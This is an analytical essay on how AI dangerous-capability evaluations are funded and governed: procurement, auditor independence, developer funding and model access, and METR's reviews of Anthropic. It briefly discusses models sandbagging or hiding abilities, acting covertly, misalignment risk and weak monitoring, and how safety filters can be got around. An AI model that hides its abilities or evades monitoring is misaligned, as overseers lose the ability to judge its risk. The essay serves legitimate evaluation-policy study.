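The secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't report errors in a test they have never seen, so the buyer has to pay somebody to look for them. A secret virology test could easily have as many faults as FrontierMath did. Other scientists can't build on the work either, and the people who did it get no publication to show a future employer. A buyer could reduce these problems by owning the questions but letting the supplier publish its methods, human baselines and validity checks.

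A detailed specification can also commit both sides to the wrong task. Suppose the supplier finds in month three that the newest models correctly answer nearly all the pilot questions. A researcher with core funding would drop the questions and try something else. The supplier must persuade officials to amend the contract, and may find it easier to deliver 200 questions that everyone knows are too easy.

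Government contracts also involve a lot of paperwork. The European Commission needed more than 60 pages to specify two public chatbots, one of them to help small firms with the EU's AI law. Buyers also often want proof of similar past work, which a new organisation can't provide. Unsuccessful bidders aren't paid for the time they spend on their bids. The AI Security Institute received 18 bids for its hacking and autonomy contract. If each took 100 hours to write, the 17 losing bidders would have spent 1,700 hours in total, about a year of one person's work.

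One American purchase took four and a half months from the first notice to the choice of suppliers. NIST posted a notice for *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) on 2 April 2025, then issued the full request and amended it several times to answer bidders' questions. It warned bidders that it still lacked approvals required under the Trump administration's cost-cutting order, and that it would not repay their bidding costs if it had to cancel. NIST chose its suppliers on 14 August.

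### The Air Force lets firms choose

Economists have tested how tightly a government should specify research. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) studies the US Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which federal agencies buy research from small firms.

The Air Force traditionally ran competitions on narrow topics, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 it added an open competition alongside these, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Policymakers hoped to attract new companies because they worried that the established contractors had become less innovative and that some small firms relied on repeated SBIR awards without producing anything the military used.

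Both competitions used the same selection process. Evaluators gave each proposal separate scores for its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded the proposals above a cutoff that depended on its budget. Howell and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, comparing firms on either side of the cutoff. They ranked the lowest-scoring winner in each competition 1 and the highest-scoring loser −1, and gave less weight to firms further from the cutoff.

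Evaluators would have struggled to bias this comparison by lifting favoured applicants above the award cutoff, because none of them controlled the whole score. For 81% of applicants, at least one sub-score overlapped with those on the other side of the cutoff, as when a losing applicant outscored a winner on technology. Firms just above and below the cutoff also looked similar before the award.

The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The economists followed them until January 2023 and estimated a model that, in simplified form, is

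*Y = α + β₁ · Award + β₂ · (Award × Open) + controls*

*Y* is 1 if the firm later achieved an outcome, such as a military contract outside SBIR, and 0 otherwise. *Award* is 1 for winners, and *Open* is 1 in the open competition. The controls include the firm's score, its rank and the competition it entered. The effect of winning a narrow award is *β₁*, and the effect of winning an open one is *β₁ + β₂*. For later military contracts, *β₁* was −8.6 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and *β₂* was 20.0. Winning an open award therefore raised a firm's chance of a later military contract by 11.4 percentage points.

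| Later outcome | Effect of a narrow award | Effect of an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | No clear effect | +11.4 points |
| Venture capital | No effect | About +12 points |
| Any patent | Negative, weak evidence | +8.9 points |
| Patent of above-median originality | No effect | +7 points |
| More than one further SBIR award | Positive, weak evidence | No effect |

These effects are large, equal to 69% of the sample's average rate for military contracts and 79% for patents. The open awards were also much smaller than the others, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine months. Anduril, a start-up that makes military hardware and software, was an early winner. Its first US government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts.

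The open competition attracted somewhat different firms, with more applicants that had venture capital and more in places like Silicon Valley. If such firms make better use of any award, the Air Force could have recruited them and kept its narrow topics. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a narrow competition before an open one. Winning the open award still raised these firms' chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points. The researchers also measured how varied the proposals were in each narrow competition, as a sign of how much freedom firms had. Awards in the broader topics led to more patents than awards in the most specific ones, which seem to have discouraged patenting.

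The most likely explanation is that the Air Force did not know what was available. Firms could show it a military use for something they were already developing for civilian customers, and then show investors that a very large customer was interested. Even a $50,000 award had some effect because it could lead to bigger contracts.

We can be more confident in the general pattern than in the exact numbers. The p-value for the 11.4-point effect is 0.019, which implies a plausible range of roughly 2 to 21 points. The evidence that narrow awards lead to more SBIR awards is only weakly significant, although the same pattern appears in data from before the open competition existed. The team also wasn't entirely independent, since Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell served as an unpaid government employee to do the research.

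### What an open competition could do for evaluation

The Air Force didn't know what firms could offer, and officials who commission AI evaluations can have the same problem. Officials who write a specification for virology questions may never have heard of a cheaper way to predict the result of a laboratory trial, and an evaluator who has thought of one can't propose it in a competition for those questions.

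The measures of success apply less well to evaluations, because neither patents nor venture capital would show that a test is valid. Later military contracts are a good measure for the Air Force because, as Howell and colleagues explain, technology from SBIR reaches military users only through a further contract. A regulator, however, can use a finished test immediately, without a further contract. A narrow contract that produced one excellent test and led to nothing else would therefore be a success for the regulator, even though it would look like a failure in the Air Force data.

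Open awards also worked partly because firms could sell the same technology to civilians and hope for a defence contract worth millions. They should work less well for evaluations, because an evaluator that gives its test to a government and promises to keep it secret can't sell that test to anyone else, and government contracts for evaluation are small.

An open competition could also draw too narrow a range of proposals, a problem the Air Force did not face to the same degree. When Open Philanthropy invited several kinds of evaluation research in 2025, it received plenty of benchmark proposals and too few of the other kinds. A government that invited any idea would probably get the same result, unless its judges gave high marks for evidence that scores track real-world ability.

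A middle course is to name a broad area and let bidders decide what to build. The US Department of Energy's SBIR programme typically does this, with topics such as solar hardware and software that are much broader than those in the Air Force's narrow competitions, and Howell's earlier study of the programme found clear benefits. An evaluation buyer could similarly describe the decision it has to make, such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards against helping amateurs with viruses, and let bidders propose how to inform it. It could pay ten teams £40,000 each for three months to show that their method is promising, then give a larger contract to the best two. The first stage would cost £400,000, and the buyer would know a good deal more when it wrote the specification for the second.

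### The European tender

The largest public purchase of this kind in Europe falls between the Air Force's two approaches. The European Commission opened the tender in May 2025 to help its AI Office enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total at €9,080,000, divided into six lots. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gives 25 August as the deadline for bids.

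| Lot | Subject | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Hacking | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Social risks such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, explains the legal purpose of these contracts. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. Results from the contracts could therefore inform a decision to request either step.

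The suppliers for the first five lots have broadly similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a harm might occur and to set thresholds. They then develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. They also brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and ways of eliciting better performance. The office can order more complex work, such as red-teaming or an uplift study, when it needs it.

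This arrangement partly avoids the risk of fixing tasks too early. The Commission chose the six subjects in advance, but it left the scenarios and thresholds to the workshops and can order further studies as models change. The process is still slow, because work began in January 2026, about eight months after the tender opened. That delay is more than half the useful life of FrontierMath Tier 4.

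A consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, won the first lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. SecureBio (2026) says its role is to supply existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones for threats they miss, compare models with human experts, and build the software to run the evaluations. The comparison with experts is welcome because most published benchmarks lack one.

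FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. A team led by the consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on social risks. The team includes the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit and academics from Leiden and Oxford, and it expects to work until the end of 2028.

None of these winners has announced a price, but the total budget is €9.08 million for six lots over three years, an average of about €0.5 million per lot per year. Annual budgets range from €360,000 for the software lot to about €670,000 for the hacking lot. The hacking lot's entire three-year budget is less than the $3.39 million that Good Ventures gave Dawn Song's team at Berkeley for one hacking benchmark.

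The first lot's €1.8 million has to support six organisations for three years, or about €100,000 a year each if they share it equally. That is enough for question sets, expert red-teaming and perhaps a small uplift study, which could reveal a possible danger. The Commission would need more money for a conclusive laboratory trial to measure that danger properly. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues would need about 860 people to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%. If each person took part for 156 hours, the entire budget would come to roughly €13 per hour of their time, with nothing left for a laboratory or staff.

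### American and British contracts

In August 2025 NIST signed agreements for chemical and biological tests with Battelle, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science, on behalf of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The agreements ran for a year, and NIST could extend them for up to four more.

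These are basic ordering agreements. As Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* explains, agencies use them when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it or at what price. The agency and supplier settle the legal terms in advance, so the agency can place orders quickly. This suits evaluation rather well. If a new model is unexpectedly good at troubleshooting experiments, NIST can order a test of that skill without starting another four-month competition.

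The supplier bears more uncertainty. The agreements have a $3 million ceiling but don't commit NIST to spending any of it. If the five suppliers share the ceiling over five years, it comes to $120,000 per supplier per year, and even if each has its own $3 million, only $600,000. SecureBio received its first order, for $331,800, in October 2025. Signature Science (2025) offers to run laboratory uplift studies, but it would be unwise to hire staff for one before NIST ordered it.

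British contracts vary much more. In the most tightly directed one, DSIT's *AISI ChemBio*, the supplier writes chemistry and biology questions, prepares marking guides and provides human baselines, and the AI Security Institute gives detailed guidance on every deliverable. The institute's staff do most of the scientific thinking and pay the supplier for extra labour, which is sensible if they know what they want.

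A contract from October 2024 had a less promising goal. DSIT paid the firm Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations, aiming to find enough to "massively increase the number of evaluations" the institute could run (DSIT, 2025). The contract lasted a little over five months. An administrator who must spend money that quickly, and whose stated aim is more tests, will find benchmarks much easier to buy than uplift trials. The full specification may well have included quality standards that the published summary leaves out.

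Other contracts look more like core funding. The institute's hacking and autonomy contract went to Rethink Priorities UK and covers research and evaluations in general terms. DSIT first estimated its value at £2.5 million, but the final figure was £5 million. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, got £10.5 million to run a Centre for AI Measurement for four years from April 2026, or about £2.6 million a year, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2026). The centre's work will include research on how to evaluate highly capable AI systems. A contract can therefore give researchers time and freedom if the buyer wants that.

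The institute has also paid for criticism of its own work. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records that SaferAI received £63,542.92 to review the institute's methods for assessing risk. This is far less than the cost of the tests that depend on those methods, and more evaluation funders should do the same. But the institute both chose and paid its reviewer, which gives the reviewer some reason to soften its criticism. DSIT also awarded the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons only one supplier could do the work.

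### The same few names

SecureBio has contracts with the American and European authorities. SaferAI advises the European Commission and has reviewed the British institute. FAR.AI works on two of the six European lots. DSIT paid RAND's European arm £348,959 for six months' work on monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2026), and RAND is also a partner in METR's Canary project. Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI before winning the lot on social risks.

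This could simply mean that few organisations know how to do the work. SecureBio was already known for its virology research, and two governments chose it separately, which is better evidence of skill than two contracts from the same office. However, the first contract may have helped it win the second, because work for one government is a strong reference in a bid to another.

Lock-in means an organisation keeps winning because it has won before. Economists can separate this from skill by comparing near-identical winners and losers, as Howell and colleagues did, but nobody can do that with six European lots. A cruder measure is the share of awards that go to newcomers. In 2019, about half of the Department of Energy's SBIR winners had won nothing from the programme in the previous three years, compared with about a quarter at the Department of Defense.

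So far, the evaluation market looks fairly open by that standard, mainly because it is new. NIST's purchase had no earlier supplier to favour. Small or medium-sized organisations submitted 13 of the 18 bids for the British hacking and autonomy contract, and one of them won. The British institute has said in DSIT's *AI Strategic Business Partner* that it hires outside partners partly to stimulate a wider market for safety research. The first renewals will be a better test, since the early winners will by then know the buyers' staff, software and confidential information.

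A regulator can become too dependent on one consortium's view, even if that consortium won on merit. In the European tender, each winning team helps decide which scenarios matter, writes the tests for them and briefs the AI Office on new risks. If the team on biology overlooks a route to a weapon, the tests won't cover it, and the briefings may not either. The team also has a mild financial interest in reporting risks that call for further studies, because it could be paid to carry them out.

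Small organisations that help a regulator oversee companies may also want work from those companies. The AI Office has begun to consider what independence should require of evaluators hired by developers. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to the Office's workshop on the subject, planned for July.

If the Commission has enough rights to its private tools, and enough documentation, to let another organisation run them, it could pay a team outside the consortium to repeat a sample of the tests each year and look for threats that the original scenarios left out. That team would learn the tools as it worked, so the Commission would have at least one other credible bidder when the contracts end in 2028.

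## Money and model access from AI developers

A government can write a secret test of biological weapons skills, but it can't run the test on an unreleased model unless the developer agrees or a law compels the developer to allow it. A handful of companies hold these models, have plenty of money for testing, and decide which outsiders see their internal results. Evaluators who take a developer's money have a reason to go easy on it, but they would still need its cooperation if they refused the money.

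Developers support outside evaluation in four ways. They pay evaluators to test their models. They give grants, either alone or through a fund that several companies share. They provide computing credits and free use of their models. They can also give access to things that nobody sells, such as unreleased models, versions without safety training, and records of how a model behaved during training.

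Fees create the most obvious conflict of interest, because a client who dislikes this year's findings can hire someone else next year. A grant for a public benchmark creates less of a conflict because the benchmark will test every company's models, though the developer funding it still picks the subject. Credits can make evaluators dependent on a developer, since a team that uses $500,000 of free tokens a year would have to raise that sum if the developer stopped providing them. Access is the hardest to replace. If Anthropic denies an evaluator access to its next model, no foundation can provide it instead.

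### Who should pay the inspector

The best causal evidence on this question comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an approved private firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had independent technicians repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings (back-checking). In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed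 with the technicians'.

The technicians also took readings under the ordinary system, where auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

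Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The old system's problem was therefore its incentives more than a shortage of honest auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Central payment alone might even do harm, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks could stay home and make up the numbers.

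AI evaluators probably face the same temptation when the company they are testing can replace them, but the remedy is harder to apply to AI evaluation. A technician can repeat a pollution reading within weeks and compare it with a legal limit. An eight-week laboratory trial costs more to repeat, and evaluators don't agree on how to measure whether a model might act against its developer.

An evaluator can also produce a false pass without lying. A Gujarat auditor had to write down a wrong number, but a team testing a model for hacking skill only has to put less effort into prompts and tools, and its low score will be accurate for the test it ran. A back-check would therefore have to repeat the elicitation as well as the scoring, preferably with a team paid more for finding abilities the original evaluator missed.

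Random assignment also needs enough inspectors to choose from. If only two organisations can run a laboratory trial with a virus, choosing between them at random changes very little. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution because a regulator with legal powers read the audits, but in most countries an AI developer that gets a bad report decides for itself how to respond.

### The FrontierMath dispute

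Epoch AI presented its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored under 2%. FrontierMath later turned out to contain many errors.

The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2025, when it emerged that some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had also received most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI was holding back a set of problems to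 check that OpenAI kept to this.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise, and later models did as well on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see as on those it could. But a developer with the answers can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by testing twenty versions of a model and announcing the best score. In its 2025 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving qualified the o3 score by noting that OpenAI had run the test itself, with much more computing than earlier models used, and had access to the benchmark. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That version was not the model OpenAI had tested in December and used less computing, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

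Epoch AI's secrecy about OpenAI's funding did more damage than the funding itself. If Epoch AI had named its funder in November, mathematicians could have decided whether they wanted to help OpenAI, and readers could have treated the December score with due caution. FrontierMath was also a good benchmark by the standards of the time, and it's not obvious that anyone else would have paid for it.

### Grants and credits from developers

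In July 2024, Anthropic offered to fund outside work on dangerous capabilities in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*. It wanted tests of hacking, biological and chemical weapons skills, and autonomy, partly to decide when a model had reached the next tier of Anthropic's safety policy. It asked applicants to aim for hard tasks, realistic threats and comparisons with human experts.

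Other things being equal, Anthropic also preferred a test with thousands of tasks to one with a hundred. The year before, Open Philanthropy had been willing to accept ten or twenty. A developer that wants to test many versions of a model during training has good reason to prefer a large, automated test, but tests of this kind most easily become shallow. On the other hand, a company that commissions a test for its own safety policy has a specific decision to make based on the result, while most academic benchmarks are not tied to a decision. But a grantee in such a programme is unlikely to ask whether the policy's tiers are drawn correctly.

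The terms of a newer Anthropic programme address most of the complaints about FrontierMath. In 2026 the company offered $5 million for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing, including benchmarks of whether chatbots respond safely to people in distress. Grants are typically $500,000 to $1.5 million (Vota, 2026, *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*), enough for three to ten teams. Anthropic promises not to veto or delay findings, and grantees must disclose the funding in everything they publish. Grantees also get research access to models or credits, and occasional technical advice.

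These terms protect a team only once it has a grant. If Anthropic turned a team down because its question was awkward, outsiders would rarely hear about it. The programme also requires grantees to open-source every evaluation. This suits mental health, where translators and local doctors can improve a public test. For tests of biological weapons skills, a funder would have to let grantees publish their conclusions without requiring them to publish the tasks.

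A shared fund makes it harder for any one company to punish a grantee who embarrasses it, because the grantee's next grant would still have other donors behind it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies, several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn. The money was mainly for new ways to evaluate and red-team models, and the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, was to administer it.

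But the companies share some interests. None of them would gain from a study showing that every frontier model is too dangerous to release, and pooling their money doesn't change that. The fund was also small, starting with about $10 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy spent on its 2023 benchmark call.

Thinking Machines Lab offers credits for its fine-tuning service, Tinker. The credits support safety research on open-weight models, which grantees can examine without anyone's permission. One suggested project is to fine-tune a model adversarially and see whether a dangerous ability returns. If it does, the model's safety training had only suppressed the ability, and anyone who downloads the model could bring it back. Another suggested project is to estimate marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

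AI developers' credits support useful research at relatively little cost to the company. But credits don't pay salaries or compensate volunteers, so a team also needs another funder. They also favour experiments that the developer's service can run. A researcher who has $50,000 of fine-tuning credits and no other money will study fine-tuning, even if an uplift trial would answer the question better.

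### Who takes the money

METR has the clearest published funding policy among the best-known independent evaluators. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or donations made at their direction. A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income, and the UK's AI Security Institute is also a funder. METR makes significant use of free tokens from developers, for engineering and research as well as evaluations.

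The tokens are an exception, though a much smaller one than a fee would be. Apollo Research and Epoch AI have gone further by selling some of their work, and Epoch AI's customers have included OpenAI. Anthropic says an independent evaluator should not depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates. An evaluator that works in a developer's office, on the developer's computers, comes close to depending on it operationally.

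AI developers can also pay evaluators by hiring them or buying their company. OpenAI recently chose Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A possible sale at that price could influence an evaluator far more than any testing fee, and a policy on donations wouldn't cover it.

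METR's independence has critics too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff from examining Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

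Gyges is right about the authority. The argument about social ties is harder to judge, because METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic still gave METR more access later that year. This makes it hard to describe METR as captive to Anthropic, though one case doesn't show how an evaluator would behave if the finding threatened a product launch, and outsiders can't see any criticisms that METR softened or left out.

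### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It uses these to define three levels of access and matches the levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

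| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries only, including to versions without safety training, with the model's reasoning visible | System prompt, outline of training topics, summary of internal test results | At least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities or weak safeguards |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, sampling settings and the probabilities of possible outputs | Also detailed test methods and settings for tools | At least 20 working days | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do |
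| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity and full access to its safety filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | More than 20 working days | Whether the model may be hiding abilities, and whether the developer's own claims hold up |

At the lowest level of access, the evaluator can ask the model questions and read the answers. This is more useful if the developer supplies a version without safety training, because the evaluator can then tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But an evaluator can't try every possible prompt. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts, the evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

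AL2 lets evaluators make some measurements with far fewer queries. If a model picks the right answer to a virology question 30% of the time, ten attempts give an estimate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and even 100 attempts leave an error of about 5 points. An evaluator who can see the probability the model assigns to each answer can get the 30% figure from a single query, though this works neatly only for short answers. Fine-tuning also helps because a little training on the evaluator's own examples may bring out an ability that prompting alone did not.

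At AL3, evaluators can look inside the model while it works. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on open models in which these methods revealed harmful behaviour that question-and-answer testing had missed, and they expect the methods to help detect sandbagging. In January 2026 they believed that no outside evaluator had yet tried such methods on a closed model. Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models may provide an early test. Nobody has yet measured how much more accurate evaluations of closed frontier models are at AL3 than at AL1.

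Time is the easiest of these for developers to give, but it is often the scarcest. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but not to build a new one, find out why it failed and run it again. More information also doesn't help much if evaluators have no time to read it.

A grant can't make up for a lack of access to the model. A team might have $1 million to find out how much a new model could help someone attack a power station, but be able to test only the public version. Safety filters would block many of the team's questions, so it couldn't tell what the model would do for an attacker who got past them. Usage limits might keep the team from running enough attempts to measure a low success rate, and testing couldn't start until the model was released. Another $1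 million would buy more tasks and better graders, but the results would still reflect the filters as much as the model. If the developer provided an unfiltered version a month before release, a grant of $200,000 might well produce better evidence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows the difference access makes. Anthropic argues in part that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. In October, METR published a fairly light review of the company's case on misalignment, and in November it published the results of a much deeper investigation into automated AI research.

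Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

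The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove parts of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from the company, but did not change its conclusions.

The deeper investigation asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the team also had company hardware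 and office space, and that Anthropic had given up its veto over publication.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based largely on a combined index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

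METR also reviewed the matching part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer might prefer not to make such a judgement about itself, and METR could hardly have made it from benchmark scores alone.

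Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could no longer block publication, but it could still remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

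METR had secured the right to disclose redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers would not have known how much was missing. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR admits that companies could deny it access in future if it criticises redactions. The Gujarat auditors faced the same pressure, although in METR's case no payment was involved.

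More access doesn't always mean more secrecy. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. The November investigation dealt with how a company improves its models, and the best evidence on that is also the most valuable to a rival.

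Before that investigation appeared, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements they can't inspect. Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's first benchmark call, now works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The warning fits the November assessment rather well. METR probably knows more about Anthropic than any outsider did a year ago, but other scientists can't check its reasoning or build on most of its data.

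Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, OpenAI can also ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. If an engineer told the evaluators that the company had skipped a safety test, they would need documents or OpenAI's agreement to report it. They can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits their conclusions.

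### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator who studies a company's safety filters learns how to get around them, and a leak could help criminals do the same. Even the output probabilities available at AL2 can reveal a model's size and design. An evaluator who works with three companies may also unintentionally carry useful ideas from one to another.

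Recent incidents at METR support these worries. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A non-profit with a few dozen staff will struggle to match the defences of a large AI company, so inviting evaluators to work on the company's own hardware may be safer than sending anything outside the company.

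Outside testing also takes time. A developer has to assign staff to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, and a month of testing can delay a release. If the model changes during that month, the evaluators will have tested a version the company never sells. The developer's engineers also know the model best. They can often get more out of it than outside evaluators can, and a benchmark written without their help may contain mistakes they would have caught quickly.

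Charnock and colleagues think companies can deal with most of these problems by borrowing methods from other industries. A company can have evaluators work in a supervised room or through a connection that keeps the model's weights inside the company. It can also give them accounts that expire, log everything they open, and assign one employee as their contact. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for frontier developers today, which seems right, since companies have already offered most of its parts at least once.

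Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions combines a public interest in not speeding up a race between developers with a private interest in not helping competitors. Both can be sincere, and readers can't tell which one explains a given redaction. A government institute with the right security clearance could review disputed redactions and decide whether they are justified, without making the evidence public.

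### Pooled funds and levies

The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose would assign auditors to companies, which would bring American AI testing closer to the Gujarat experiment. Its main weakness is that companies would choose whether to pay its fees. A company that expected a bad report could stop paying, and the clearinghouse would have an incentive to please its largest contributors.

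Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is useful, but it sets a higher standard than Anthropic's arrangement with METR currently meets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, gets most of its income from compulsory fees on those banks and can legally require them to change their practices. Even under that system, some firms could choose which supervisor to pay. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress abolished after the financial crisis. An AI levy would need to prevent companies from choosing their supervisor in this way.

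The sums are small for the companies. METR's eleven-week investigation at Anthropic took a little over half a year of one person's work. If an experienced evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, that comes to about $265,000. A levy of just over $1 million per developer would pay for four such investigations a year at each company.

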